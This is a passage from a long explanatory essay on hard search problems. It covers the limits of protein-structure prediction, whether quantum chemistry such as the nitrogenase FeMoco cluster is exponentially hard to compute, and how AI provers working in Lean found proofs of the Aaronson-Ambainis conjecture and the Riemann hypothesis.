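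Another possibility is that some proteins never reach their lowest-energy shape. Levinthal (1968), in *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?*, suggested that the native structure might be only a stable shape that the chain can reach easily. Ivankov and Finkelstein think small proteins do reach the lowest-energy shape, because they form the same structure whether they fold in a cell, refold in a test tube, or fold after chemical synthesis.

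Some proteins do get trapped in the wrong shape. Wells, Newaz and colleagues report in *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2025) that many proteins cannot refold after unfolding in a test tube, and misfold and clump together instead. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about a third of proteins fold at least one domain while the cell is still building the chain, which gives the early part time to fold before the rest can interfere. Even a very stable shape can be hard to reach. In a 1969 talk, Levinthal described a mutant enzyme that formed only below 37°C but, once formed, remained stable up to 90°C.

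### What AlphaFold solved

"Protein folding problem" can mean three questions: how a chain folds, what shape it ends up in, and which sequence would produce a desired shape. Levinthal's paradox is about how a chain folds, and protein designers look for sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating how the chain folds.

AlphaFold 2 starts by collecting related sequences, mostly from other species, and lining up their matching positions. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of the pairs that change together are close in space. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate the distances between amino acids and build a structure that fits them. DeepMind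 trained the network on structures found by experiment.

In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had not yet published, AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to experimental accuracy. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. Chakravarty, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space*, consider the problem of predicting a protein's main shape largely solved. DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, describes the team's original task as largely accomplished.

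### Where prediction still fails

Some proteins have more than one native structure. In the bacterial protein RfaH, one end of the chain changes from helices to sheets when the protein binds to a certain DNA sequence and the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Perhaps 4% to 5% of proteins switch folds in a similar way. AlphaFold usually predicts only one of the shapes.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues generated more than 280,000 structures with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The programs succeeded for 35% of the fold-switching proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, but for only one of seven outside it. AlphaFold 2 predicted several of the alternative shapes even without related sequences to compare, which suggests that it had memorised them.

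Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues think AlphaFold 2 can infer alternative shapes from related sequences. When they gave it small clusters of similar sequences, it predicted one shape of the protein RfaH from some clusters and the other shape from others. Lee and Porter tested 12 of the clusters, for RfaH and another protein, on CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without alternative shapes. None of its 1,200 predictions matched experiment. This is good evidence that the training data matter, although retraining may have changed the network in other ways. But in a broader test, CFold correctly predicted 57% of alternative shapes, mostly those that involved small or moderate changes.

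AlphaFold can also miss the effects of changes to a sequence. Two versions of the human protein BCCIP share about 80% of their sequence, but their structures differ by more than 10 ångströms, several times the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2 and 3 predict nearly the same structure for both. As with KataGo, high accuracy on typical cases doesn't guarantee good results on unusual ones. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) reports that, in a small sample of 72 proteins, AlphaFold 3 sometimes gave confident predictions for regions that have no fixed shape.

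Researchers have made less progress in predicting how proteins fold. Wells and colleagues found only six studies that provided three-dimensional structures of intermediate stages, each covering a single protein. Folding often takes microseconds to seconds, and intermediate shapes are usually too unstable for standard methods to capture. Learned models therefore have few examples to train on. AlphaFold 2 did poorly on partly built chains, and an earlier study found that eight leading predictors, including AlphaFold 2, failed on intermediate shapes of complete chains.

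Newer programs address some of these gaps. BioEmu estimates how much time a protein spends in each of its shapes, and its training data included almost 100 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion. But for the human immune protein pro-interleukin-18, BioEmu's starting structure was wrong by more than 20 ångströms, as were those from AlphaFold 2 and 3. Other researchers later got both versions of AlphaFold close to the right structure by editing the set of related sequences.

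Other successors have different purposes. ESMFold2, which Biohub (2026) released in May, predicts structures quickly using a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Isomorphic Labs reports that its drug-design system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules.

Researchers also combine learned models with physical simulations. The model generates candidate shapes, and the simulation estimates how stable they are and how the protein moves between them. The simulations take a lot of computing time. For some proteins, even the longest ones run without artificially speeding up the protein's motion capture only one or two of the slow shape changes.

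## Is the chemistry of molecules exponentially hard to compute?

Binding strengths, reaction rates and the shapes of proteins all depend on electrons, which obey quantum mechanics. In principle, chemists could calculate these properties without making the molecule, but a full description of the electrons' quantum state is enormous. An electron's spin can be up, down or a combination of both, so describing it takes two numbers, called amplitudes. A group of n spins has 2^n joint settings, and a general state needs an amplitude for each. For 300 spins, that is about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes, more than the 10^90 bits in Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe.

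Nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, is a real example. The reaction happens at a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and one carbon atom, called FeMoco. *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016) models the cluster's most important electrons as 54 electrons in 54 orbitals. Each orbital can hold one electron of each spin. If 27 electrons have each spin, each group of 27 can fill the orbitals in about 1.9 × 10^15 ways, which gives about 3.8 × 10^30 configurations in all.

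A list of 3.8 × 10^30 amplitudes describes a single candidate, whereas each of the 2^128 keys an attacker might try is a separate candidate. A chemist looks for the list with the lowest energy, known as the ground state, because most molecules are in or near that state at ordinary temperatures. The energy is a graded score, and no list can score below the true ground state. A computer with enough memory could find the ground state by ordinary linear algebra, without guessing. The practical question is whether a far shorter description is accurate enough.

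### Hard in the worst case

A system's Hamiltonian is the formula for its energy, and it is local if each term involves only a few particles. In 2006 Kempe, Kitaev and Regev proved that finding the ground-state energy of a local Hamiltonian is QMA-hard, even when each term involves only two particles. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, so most experts expect that even a quantum computer could not solve every such problem quickly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) caution in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* that the Hamiltonians in such proofs may have little to do with ordinary chemistry.

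The difficulty also depends on the required precision. Lee and colleagues describe a proof that an ordinary computer with a good first guess can quickly estimate the energy to within a fixed fraction of its overall scale. If that fraction has to shrink as the system grows, the task becomes as hard as any problem a quantum computer can solve quickly. Chemists usually want an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 1.6 thousandths of a hartree, the atomic unit of energy. For a larger model of FeMoco, that is one part in 14 million of the total energy.

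The physicist Walter Kohn used the term "exponential wall" for how fast the description of a molecule grows with its number of electrons. *Many Electrons and the Photon Field* (2021) quotes his view that the full wave function, the complete list of amplitudes, is "not a legitimate concept" beyond about 1,000 electrons. Fulde (2015), in *Wavefunctions for large systems as basis for electronic structure calculations*, separates two difficulties. The storage needed for the wave function grows exponentially, and the overlap between any approximation and the true wave function shrinks exponentially. For example, if the overlap is 99% for each of 1,000 independent parts, it is 0.004% for the whole.

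A state with poor overlap can still give a useful energy, however. Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, points out that a reaction changes only part of a molecule, so errors elsewhere largely cancel when chemists compare energies before and after.

### Why most molecules are easier

Chan's main explanation is locality. In neutral matter, the charges of nuclei and electrons mostly cancel at a distance, so electrons mainly affect their neighbours. Entanglement, the quantum connection that prevents physicists from describing two parts of a system separately, is also mostly local. In most ground states, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows roughly with the area of the region's boundary, not with its volume. This can allow a short description of the state, much as the program that counted Go positions needed to track only the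 border of the filled area.

Calculations support the view that the chemistry of molecules is not exponentially hard to compute, but nobody has proved this for molecules in general. Lee and colleagues applied a method that exploits locality to chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, and the computing time grew almost in proportion to length. For shorter chains, where measurements exist, the error per carbon atom stayed constant.

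Locality doesn't guarantee an easy search. Suppose three atoms form a triangle and each pair has lower energy when its spins point in opposite directions. At least one pair must then point the same way. Large systems with many such conflicts are frustrated, like the proteins that get stuck while folding, and finding their lowest-energy arrangement can take exponential time. Chan conjectures that any exponential difficulty in chemistry comes from this kind of search among simple starting points. The problem would then be NP-hard but not QMA-hard.

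### Three shortcuts and where they fail

Density functional theory, which Kohn developed with colleagues in the 1960s, replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point in space. *The education of Walter Kohn and the creation of density functional theory* (2014) recounts that many chemists distrusted it at first because they thought the wave function was indispensable. The density determines the ground-state energy, but chemists have to approximate one term in the formula, the exchange-correlation functional, because its exact form is unknown.

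The computation required grows roughly as the cube of the system's size, and the best approximations are accurate to a few kilocalories per mole on standard tests of small molecules. They are less reliable for clusters of metal atoms, where different functionals can give different ground states. Chemists also have no setting they can turn up to reduce the error step by step.

Coupled cluster theory starts from one configuration and adds the effects of electrons jumping to other orbitals, alone or in small groups. It assumes the starting configuration is nearly right. The standard version is accurate to about 1 kilocalorie per mole for many molecules, but the computation grows roughly as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about 128. The writer Ramez Naam has used such steep growth as an argument against very fast AI progress. Versions that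 exploit locality avoid most of this growth.

Coupled cluster theory works poorly when several electron configurations matter equally, as when a bond breaks. In Chan's data for the nitrogen molecule, halving the error takes about four times as much computing at the normal bond length, but up to 128 times as much when the bond is stretched to nearly twice that length.

The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) needs no dominant configuration. It arranges the orbitals in a line and can represent at most log₂ D bits of entanglement between the two sides of any cut, where D is a number called the bond dimension. The method becomes exact as D grows. But in a compact cluster or a solid, the boundary between two halves is large, and the necessary D can grow exponentially with the area of that boundary.

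DMRG can also stop at the wrong answer. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) re-examined published DMRG energies for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, and found one that was at least 20 kilocalories per mole too high. In the paper's own tests, DMRG sometimes met strict convergence criteria while stuck in a high-energy local minimum, although a much smaller D was enough to represent a better solution.

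### What learning adds

Some problems take a lot of computation because they need many calculations, even though each one is easy. Chan estimates that predicting how strongly a drug binds takes about 10^8 energy calculations as the atoms move. To finish within a day, each calculation can take only about a millisecond, and density functional theory is far too slow for that.

A learned force field predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms directly from the atoms' positions. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released OMol25, a training set of more than 100 million density functional calculations that took about six billion processor-hours. Models trained on such data can run about 10,000 times faster than density functional calculations. They reproduce the errors of those calculations and may make additional errors on molecules unlike those in the training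 set.

Learned functionals address the errors in density functional theory itself. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, learned the unknown term from energies computed with more computationally demanding methods. Its error is about 1 kilocalorie per mole for the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms, and it takes about as much computation as simple conventional functionals. That test provides little evidence about its accuracy for metal clusters.

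A neural network can also represent the wave function by computing the amplitude of any configuration. *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025) reports an energy within about 0.3 kilocalories per mole of the DMRG value for a cluster with two iron atoms. The computing time rises quickly with cluster size. *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026), which combines a network with samples from a quantum computer, used 563 GPU-hours for a two-iron cluster and 7,219 for nitrogenase's eight-iron P-cluster.

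### Would a quantum computer be exponentially faster?

A quantum computer can store the state of n two-level systems in n qubits, so many researchers expected it to have an exponential advantage in chemistry. Lee and colleagues argued that this advantage requires both that ordinary methods need exponential time and that the quantum computer can prepare a good starting state in less than exponential time.

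The starting state matters because the standard algorithm, quantum phase estimation, finds the ground-state energy with a probability equal to the starting state's squared overlap with the ground state. Lee and colleagues found that this probability fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms in iron-sulphur clusters when the starting state was a single configuration. For FeMoco it was about 10^-7, which implies about ten million runs.

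They also tested a method that starts with an easier problem and slowly changes it into the real one. For a small model of a two-iron cluster, the time required varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting problem. The time rose as the overlap fell, which they call "reminiscent of unstructured search". So a quantum computer without a good guess can face something like key search, even when the problem has plenty of structure.

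They found no sign that classical methods need exponential resources for the molecules and simplified materials they examined. They concluded that there was not yet evidence of a general exponential quantum advantage, but they did not rule one out for particular problems. *Strong Error Bounds for Trotter & Strang-Splittings* (2023) analysed the question mathematically and found that some quantum simulations need more steps than expected. The increase is only polynomial, so an exponential advantage remains possible.

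Quantum computers could still be valuable if their advantage is less than exponential. Chen and Chan (2025), in *Framework for Robust Quantum Speedups in Practical Correlated Electronic Structure and Dynamics*, look for such advantages in problems that ordinary methods already handle well. For certain excitations in crystals, the advantage could grow as the 18th power of the distance over which electrons influence one another, so doubling that distance would increase the advantage about 260,000-fold. Gundlach (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?*, expects ordinary computers to stay ahead in many cases for at least two decades, and quantum computers to be useful first for very accurate calculations on small and medium-sized molecules.

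### The nitrogenase benchmark in 2026

Most recent work on FeMoco uses a larger model, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals and about 4 × 10^35 configurations, which Li, Li and colleagues introduced in *The electronic complexity of the ground-state of the FeMo cofactor of nitrogenase* (2018). As late as January 2025, *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* called conventional methods inadequate for FeMoco.

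A year later, *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the model's ground-state energy on ordinary computers. The team realised that the low-energy states are mostly simple, and that the difficulty lies in ranking them. There are 35 ways to arrange the metal atoms' spins, and including the possible positions of the extra electrons gives 78,750 starting points. The team used a quick method to narrow these to 840, ranked those with coupled cluster theory, and ran the most computationally demanding calculations on only a handful.

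The final estimates from coupled cluster theory and DMRG differed by 0.6 kilocalories per mole. Zhai and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 1.25 kilocalories per mole, but both estimates rely on extrapolation, which has no formal theory behind it. Their lowest proven upper bound is almost nine kilocalories per mole above their estimate. Lower bounds are far weaker. The one in *Automated generation and execution of large-scale semidefinite programs* (2026) is about 400 kilocalories per mole below an extrapolated DMRG energy.

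The result also helps quantum computers. Zhai and colleagues found a single configuration with a total overlap of about 0.45 with the states within about 1 kilocalorie per mole of the ground state. Phase estimation that starts from this configuration should need only a few runs instead of ten million.

The table compares the computing required. Its classical times assume perfect use of the Frontier supercomputer, and nobody has built any of the quantum machines. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) quotes the estimate by Low and colleagues. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes hardware designed to suppress one type of error. It covers both models of FeMoco, but the figures in the table are for the older, smaller one.

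| Calculation | Orbitals | Resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues' DMRG calculations, with extrapolation | 76 | 2.8 million core-hours | 46 seconds |
| DMRG without extrapolation, projected | 76 | 4.1 billion core-hours | 23 hours |
| Quantum, Low and colleagues | 76 | 4.5 million qubits | 8.6 hours |
| Quantum, Koh and colleagues | 76 | 15.7 million qubits | 33 hours |
| Quantum, cat qubits | 54 | 6,808 qubits | 23.6 hours |

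Koh and colleagues compared prices as well as times. They assumed that a full-scale quantum computer would rent for $7,000 an hour, the current price of a machine with just 36 qubits. Even so, ordinary computers were cheaper for six of seven test systems. For FeMoco, the quantum computer would break even at a rental price between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how the team extrapolated the classical work.

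Their results also show that the number of configurations is a poor guide to how hard a molecule is to compute. A four-iron cluster with 36 orbitals has about 10^16 configurations, and a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals has about 10^58. Yet their break-even prices imply that the iron cluster takes about 4,300 core-days of classical computing and the catalyst only 13. One configuration dominates in the catalyst, while many have comparable weight in the iron cluster.

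Knowing the ground-state energy of the model doesn't explain how nitrogenase works. The model leaves out many orbitals and the motion of the protein. Zhai and colleagues extended their approach to 404 orbitals, but could then rank states only to within about five kilocalories per mole. Chemists would also need energies for each step of the reaction.

### What remains hard

Strongly correlated materials, such as the copper-based superconductors, are hard to compute because many configurations compete and small contributions from a huge number of others still affect the energy. Chan thinks a tenfold gain in accuracy would settle most open questions about the lowest-energy states of simplified models. Predicting the temperature at which a real material becomes superconducting is still far off.

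Simulating how electrons move over time can be harder than finding their ground state. After a disturbance, entanglement often keeps growing, so a method like DMRG needs a D that grows exponentially with the simulated time. *Quantum Computing Beyond Ground State Electronic Structure* (2025) notes that ordinary computers probably cannot simulate quantum motion efficiently in general. But Lee and colleagues point out that many chemical processes are easier to simulate, because heavy atoms move almost classically and the surroundings often damp quantum effects.

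Random quantum circuits come closest to having no usable structure. They apply randomly chosen operations to qubits, which soon all become entangled, so classical simulations can't rely on locality or a dominant configuration for long. In 2024 Google estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10^25 years for a sampling task that its 105-qubit Willow chip completed in under five minutes. Such estimates can fall quickly. Google's 2019 estimate of 10,000 years for an earlier chip fell to hours within a few years, as researchers found better classical methods and exploited the chip's errors.

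## How are mathematical proofs found among so many possible derivations?

Mathematicians have an advantage over chemists and protein designers because a computer can check a finished proof completely. A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. Each statement either is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last one is the theorem. A program called a proof checker tests every step, usually in time roughly proportional to the proof's length. Most recent work uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in checker, and Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean.

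Finding a proof can be far harder than following one. The Sensitivity Conjecture, about how functions of many bits respond to changes in their input, remained open for about 30 years until Hao Huang proved it in about two pages in 2019. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson guessed that finding the proof was hundreds of thousands or even millions of times as hard as fully understanding it.

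### How fast blind search grows

With b choices at each step, there are b^L derivations of L steps. The hypothetical proof in the earlier table of search spaces has 50 steps with 100 choices at each, so it is one of 10^100 derivations. Ten more steps would raise that to 10^120, Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the universe could have performed.

Real proofs are harder to find, because the choices at a step can be unlimited. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, Euclid multiplied together all the primes on a supposedly complete list and added one. No rule of logic specifies that number, and a program that tries expressions at random has infinitely many to choose from.

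A lemma, or intermediate result, can shorten the search. If someone supplies the correct statement to aim for after every ten steps of the 50-step proof, the search splits into five searches of 10^20 derivations each. With a lemma after every five steps, it splits into ten searches of 10^10 each, which a computer can finish.

Good guesses at each step have a similar effect. Suppose only one of the 10^100 derivations works. A program that picks the right step half the time would complete the proof about once in 10^15 attempts. One that is right 90% of the time would need about 194 attempts, which reduces the search by 325 bits compared with random guessing. Learning to guess that well is hard because a checker rejects an invalid step at once but doesn't show whether a valid step leads toward a proof.

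### Gödel's question

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how many operations the best possible machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n. If that number grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians could set n so high that a problem would not be worth pursuing if the machine found nothing.

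The letter anticipated the question of whether P equals NP. A machine can find any proof in a time that grows as a fixed power of the proof's length if and only if the two are equal.

A machine that could find every short proof quickly could also break ciphers. For example, a short proof that some AES-128 key encrypts a given plaintext block to a given ciphertext block consists of the key and the few thousand steps of the encryption. Finding that proof means finding a key that fits.

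Other theorems have no short proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. It follows that no computable formula can take the length of a theorem and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every derivation up to that limit. Someone who has searched for years without success may therefore be close to a proof, far from one, or looking for one that does not exist.

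### Pigeons and holes

According to the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one in each. People see this at once by counting. A program restricted to basic logic can't use numbers, only statements such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 5", which are either true or false. To prove the principle, it has to derive a contradiction from the assumptions that every pigeon is in some hole and that no two pigeons share a hole.

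Many automatic solvers rely on a proof method called resolution, whose single rule concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes without two sharing a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of any resolution proof of this principle grows exponentially with n. The shortest known proofs take on the order of 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 holes. A better search strategy can't find a short resolution proof, because none exists.

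Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that a short proof exists if the program may define new facts. Let x(i, j) mean that pigeon i is in hole j. Cook's definition, for the first n pigeons and the first n − 1 holes, is

y(i, j) = x(i, j) or [x(i, n) and x(n + 1, j)].

If n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole, then n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. The proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon left, and the others stay where they are. Repeating the argument eventually puts two pigeons into one hole, which contradicts the assumption. For 100 holes, the proof takes about 333,000 definitions and on the order of 10^8 steps.

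Once the definitions are in place, the rest of the proof is routine. The hard part of the search is choosing which concepts to define, rather than which steps to take, because a program could define any combination of facts. Mathematicians have collected useful concepts for centuries, so a model that has learned them starts with much of that search already done.

### How AI provers work

An AI prover combines a model with a checker. The model proposes the next step or writes a whole proof, and the checker either accepts it or returns an error message that the model can use in its next attempt. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on the proofs that passed. This training needs some initial successes, just as directed evolution needs a protein with at least slight activity. Developers therefore collect huge numbers of problems that range from easy to very hard.

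Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a search adapted from its game-playing program AlphaZero. A neural network suggested steps in Lean and estimated how many more the proof would need. This estimate gave the search graded feedback, which a proof checker doesn't provide. When a step split the goal into several parts, the program had to prove all of them, much as a chess program has to answer every possible reply. For training, DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. For hard problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, but took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

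A prover's score means little without the number of attempts it made at each problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, proved 82% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. With 8,192 attempts it proved 89%, so 256 times as many attempts added about 16 problems. If a model keeps producing the same wrong idea, more attempts don't help much.

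Later systems did better in contests. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the Olympiad, matching the best school students (Binder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). According to the timeline on Lean's website, AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates before the contest ended.

Researchers have since used harder tests with problems fixed in advance. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours, without human help, to solve ten research problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers. ProofCouncil, an elaborate procedure built around OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, solved nine. Astra alone solved seven at about one-fiftieth of ProofCouncil's cost. A system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved none at a cost of about $2,000.

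*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead uses 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. Each solution must be a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

| System | Problems | Attempts or budget | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (2024) | 5 Olympiad problems | Up to three days each | 3 |
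| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | 244 in miniF2F | 32 attempts each | 82% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | 244 in miniF2F | 8,192 attempts each | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 10 from First Proof | $36 in total | 7 |
| ProofCouncil (2026) | 10 from First Proof | $1,888 in total | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 68 open Erdős problems | $300 each | 2 |

Astra did much worse on the Erdős problems, even with a far larger budget for each. The Erdős proofs had to be written in Lean, and the tests differed in other ways too. But First Proof's problems were known to have short solutions, while an open problem may have no short proof, and people have usually already tried the obvious methods on it without success.

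### A theorem about structure

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is that when the input is a long, random string of zeros and ones, a quantum computer can't answer any yes-or-no question about it with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. A pattern in the string can make such an advantage possible. If the string repeats, for example, a quantum computer can find out how often with exponentially fewer looks, which is how Shor's algorithm factors large numbers.

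Aaronson and Ambainis reduced this to a statement about polynomials. After the quantum computer looks at the string T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the string's bits, with at most 2T bits multiplied in each term. They conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably from string to string, then flipping some single bit has a noticeable effect on average, however long the string is. If they are right, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until the value hardly depends on the unread bits. For most strings, this would soon give roughly the quantum computer's probability of answering "yes".

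Experts failed to solve the problem for more than 15 years. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019, but retracted it after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson records in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. The final version shows that for a polynomial whose terms multiply at most d bits, some bit has an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶.

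Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons to trust the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have read and understood it. He adds that the theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm or quantum chemistry, because it covers only yes-or-no questions about random inputs, where there is no structure to exploit to get by with exponentially fewer looks at the input.

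### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part of 1/2. These zeros were known to have real parts between 0 and 1, but before 2026 nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width along the edges of that range. In October 2026 OpenAI published a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

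On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he describes discovering the proof while "working with Claude", so Claude probably did not conduct the search alone.

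The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to check the statement being proved as well as compile the code, because a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, which might differ subtly from the intended one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version.

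The checker could also have been flawed. Large docking screens turn up molecules that score well because of errors in the scoring, and a large search for proofs could likewise turn up a false proof that the checker accepts because of a bug. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

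Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks of all 175,187 files. One independent checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a far shorter proof of the same theorems in two editions, one compact and one more readable. The compact edition also passed Rubinstein's checks.

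The table shows how many derivations of each length there would be if every line offered 100 choices. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and the count leaves out the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses.

| Version | Lines | Possible derivations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 10^34,000,000 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 10^600,000 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 10^152,000 |

All three numbers are far larger than any physically possible search, so neither Claude nor Alpöge can have found the proof by trying derivations blindly. The numbers are also a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty. The theorem is the same in all three rows, but the exponent fell by a factor of more than 200 within five days because somebody rewrote the proof.

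Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from 13 intermediate statements but does not yet prove any of them outright.

### Why such long proofs were within reach

The computing used to find proofs is small compared with the search space. Binder estimates that AI systems used an average of 2.7 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, costing about $110, on each of nine open problems they solved. Bitcoin miners compute more hashes than that in a thirtieth of a second. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, was an exception, taking an estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations and $2.7 million. Binder warns that the estimates are very uncertain because companies publish little about their computing.

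The successful proofs also draw heavily on existing mathematics. PSI's proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that OpenAI's write-up of its zeta function result describes the contribution as making two known methods compatible. The models were searching near ideas that already worked, as evolution searches near working proteins.

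Most true statements offer no such starting point. For example, almost every string of a million bits has no description shorter than half a million bits. But Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms can prove claims of this kind only up to some fixed length. For the usual axioms of mathematics, that length is far below half a million bits, so they cannot prove this for any of the strings. Mathematicians rarely work on such questions. They prefer conjectures that connect to existing theory and have some evidence behind them, which probably makes proofs more common among famous open problems than among statements in general.

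### Counting the failures

Companies seldom list the problems their models fail to solve, so the models' success rate is unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not".

OpenAI's October release is a partial exception. It covered 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues report that the model had attempted about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372, about 6% of all the problems attempted, as fully solved and most of the rest as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Only a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than disprove false conjectures.

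OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing for each published result at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, then counting the failures, each published result took about 11 times that amount and each full solution about 17 times.

Binder ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers, so the ranking doesn't depend on which problems suit AI. Of the 100 most-mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, most of them by AI or by people who relied heavily on it. Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% of such problems a year. The ranking doesn't measure the effort spent on the 68 that remain unsolved.

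Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that the proof counters the suspicion that the famous problems AI solves just happen to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a test of dangerously advanced AI. The proof is therefore good evidence that AI can succeed on more than minor or conveniently chosen problems. It is weaker evidence of how often AI succeeds, because the hypothesis is a single problem and others just as famous, such as whether P equals NP, are still open.

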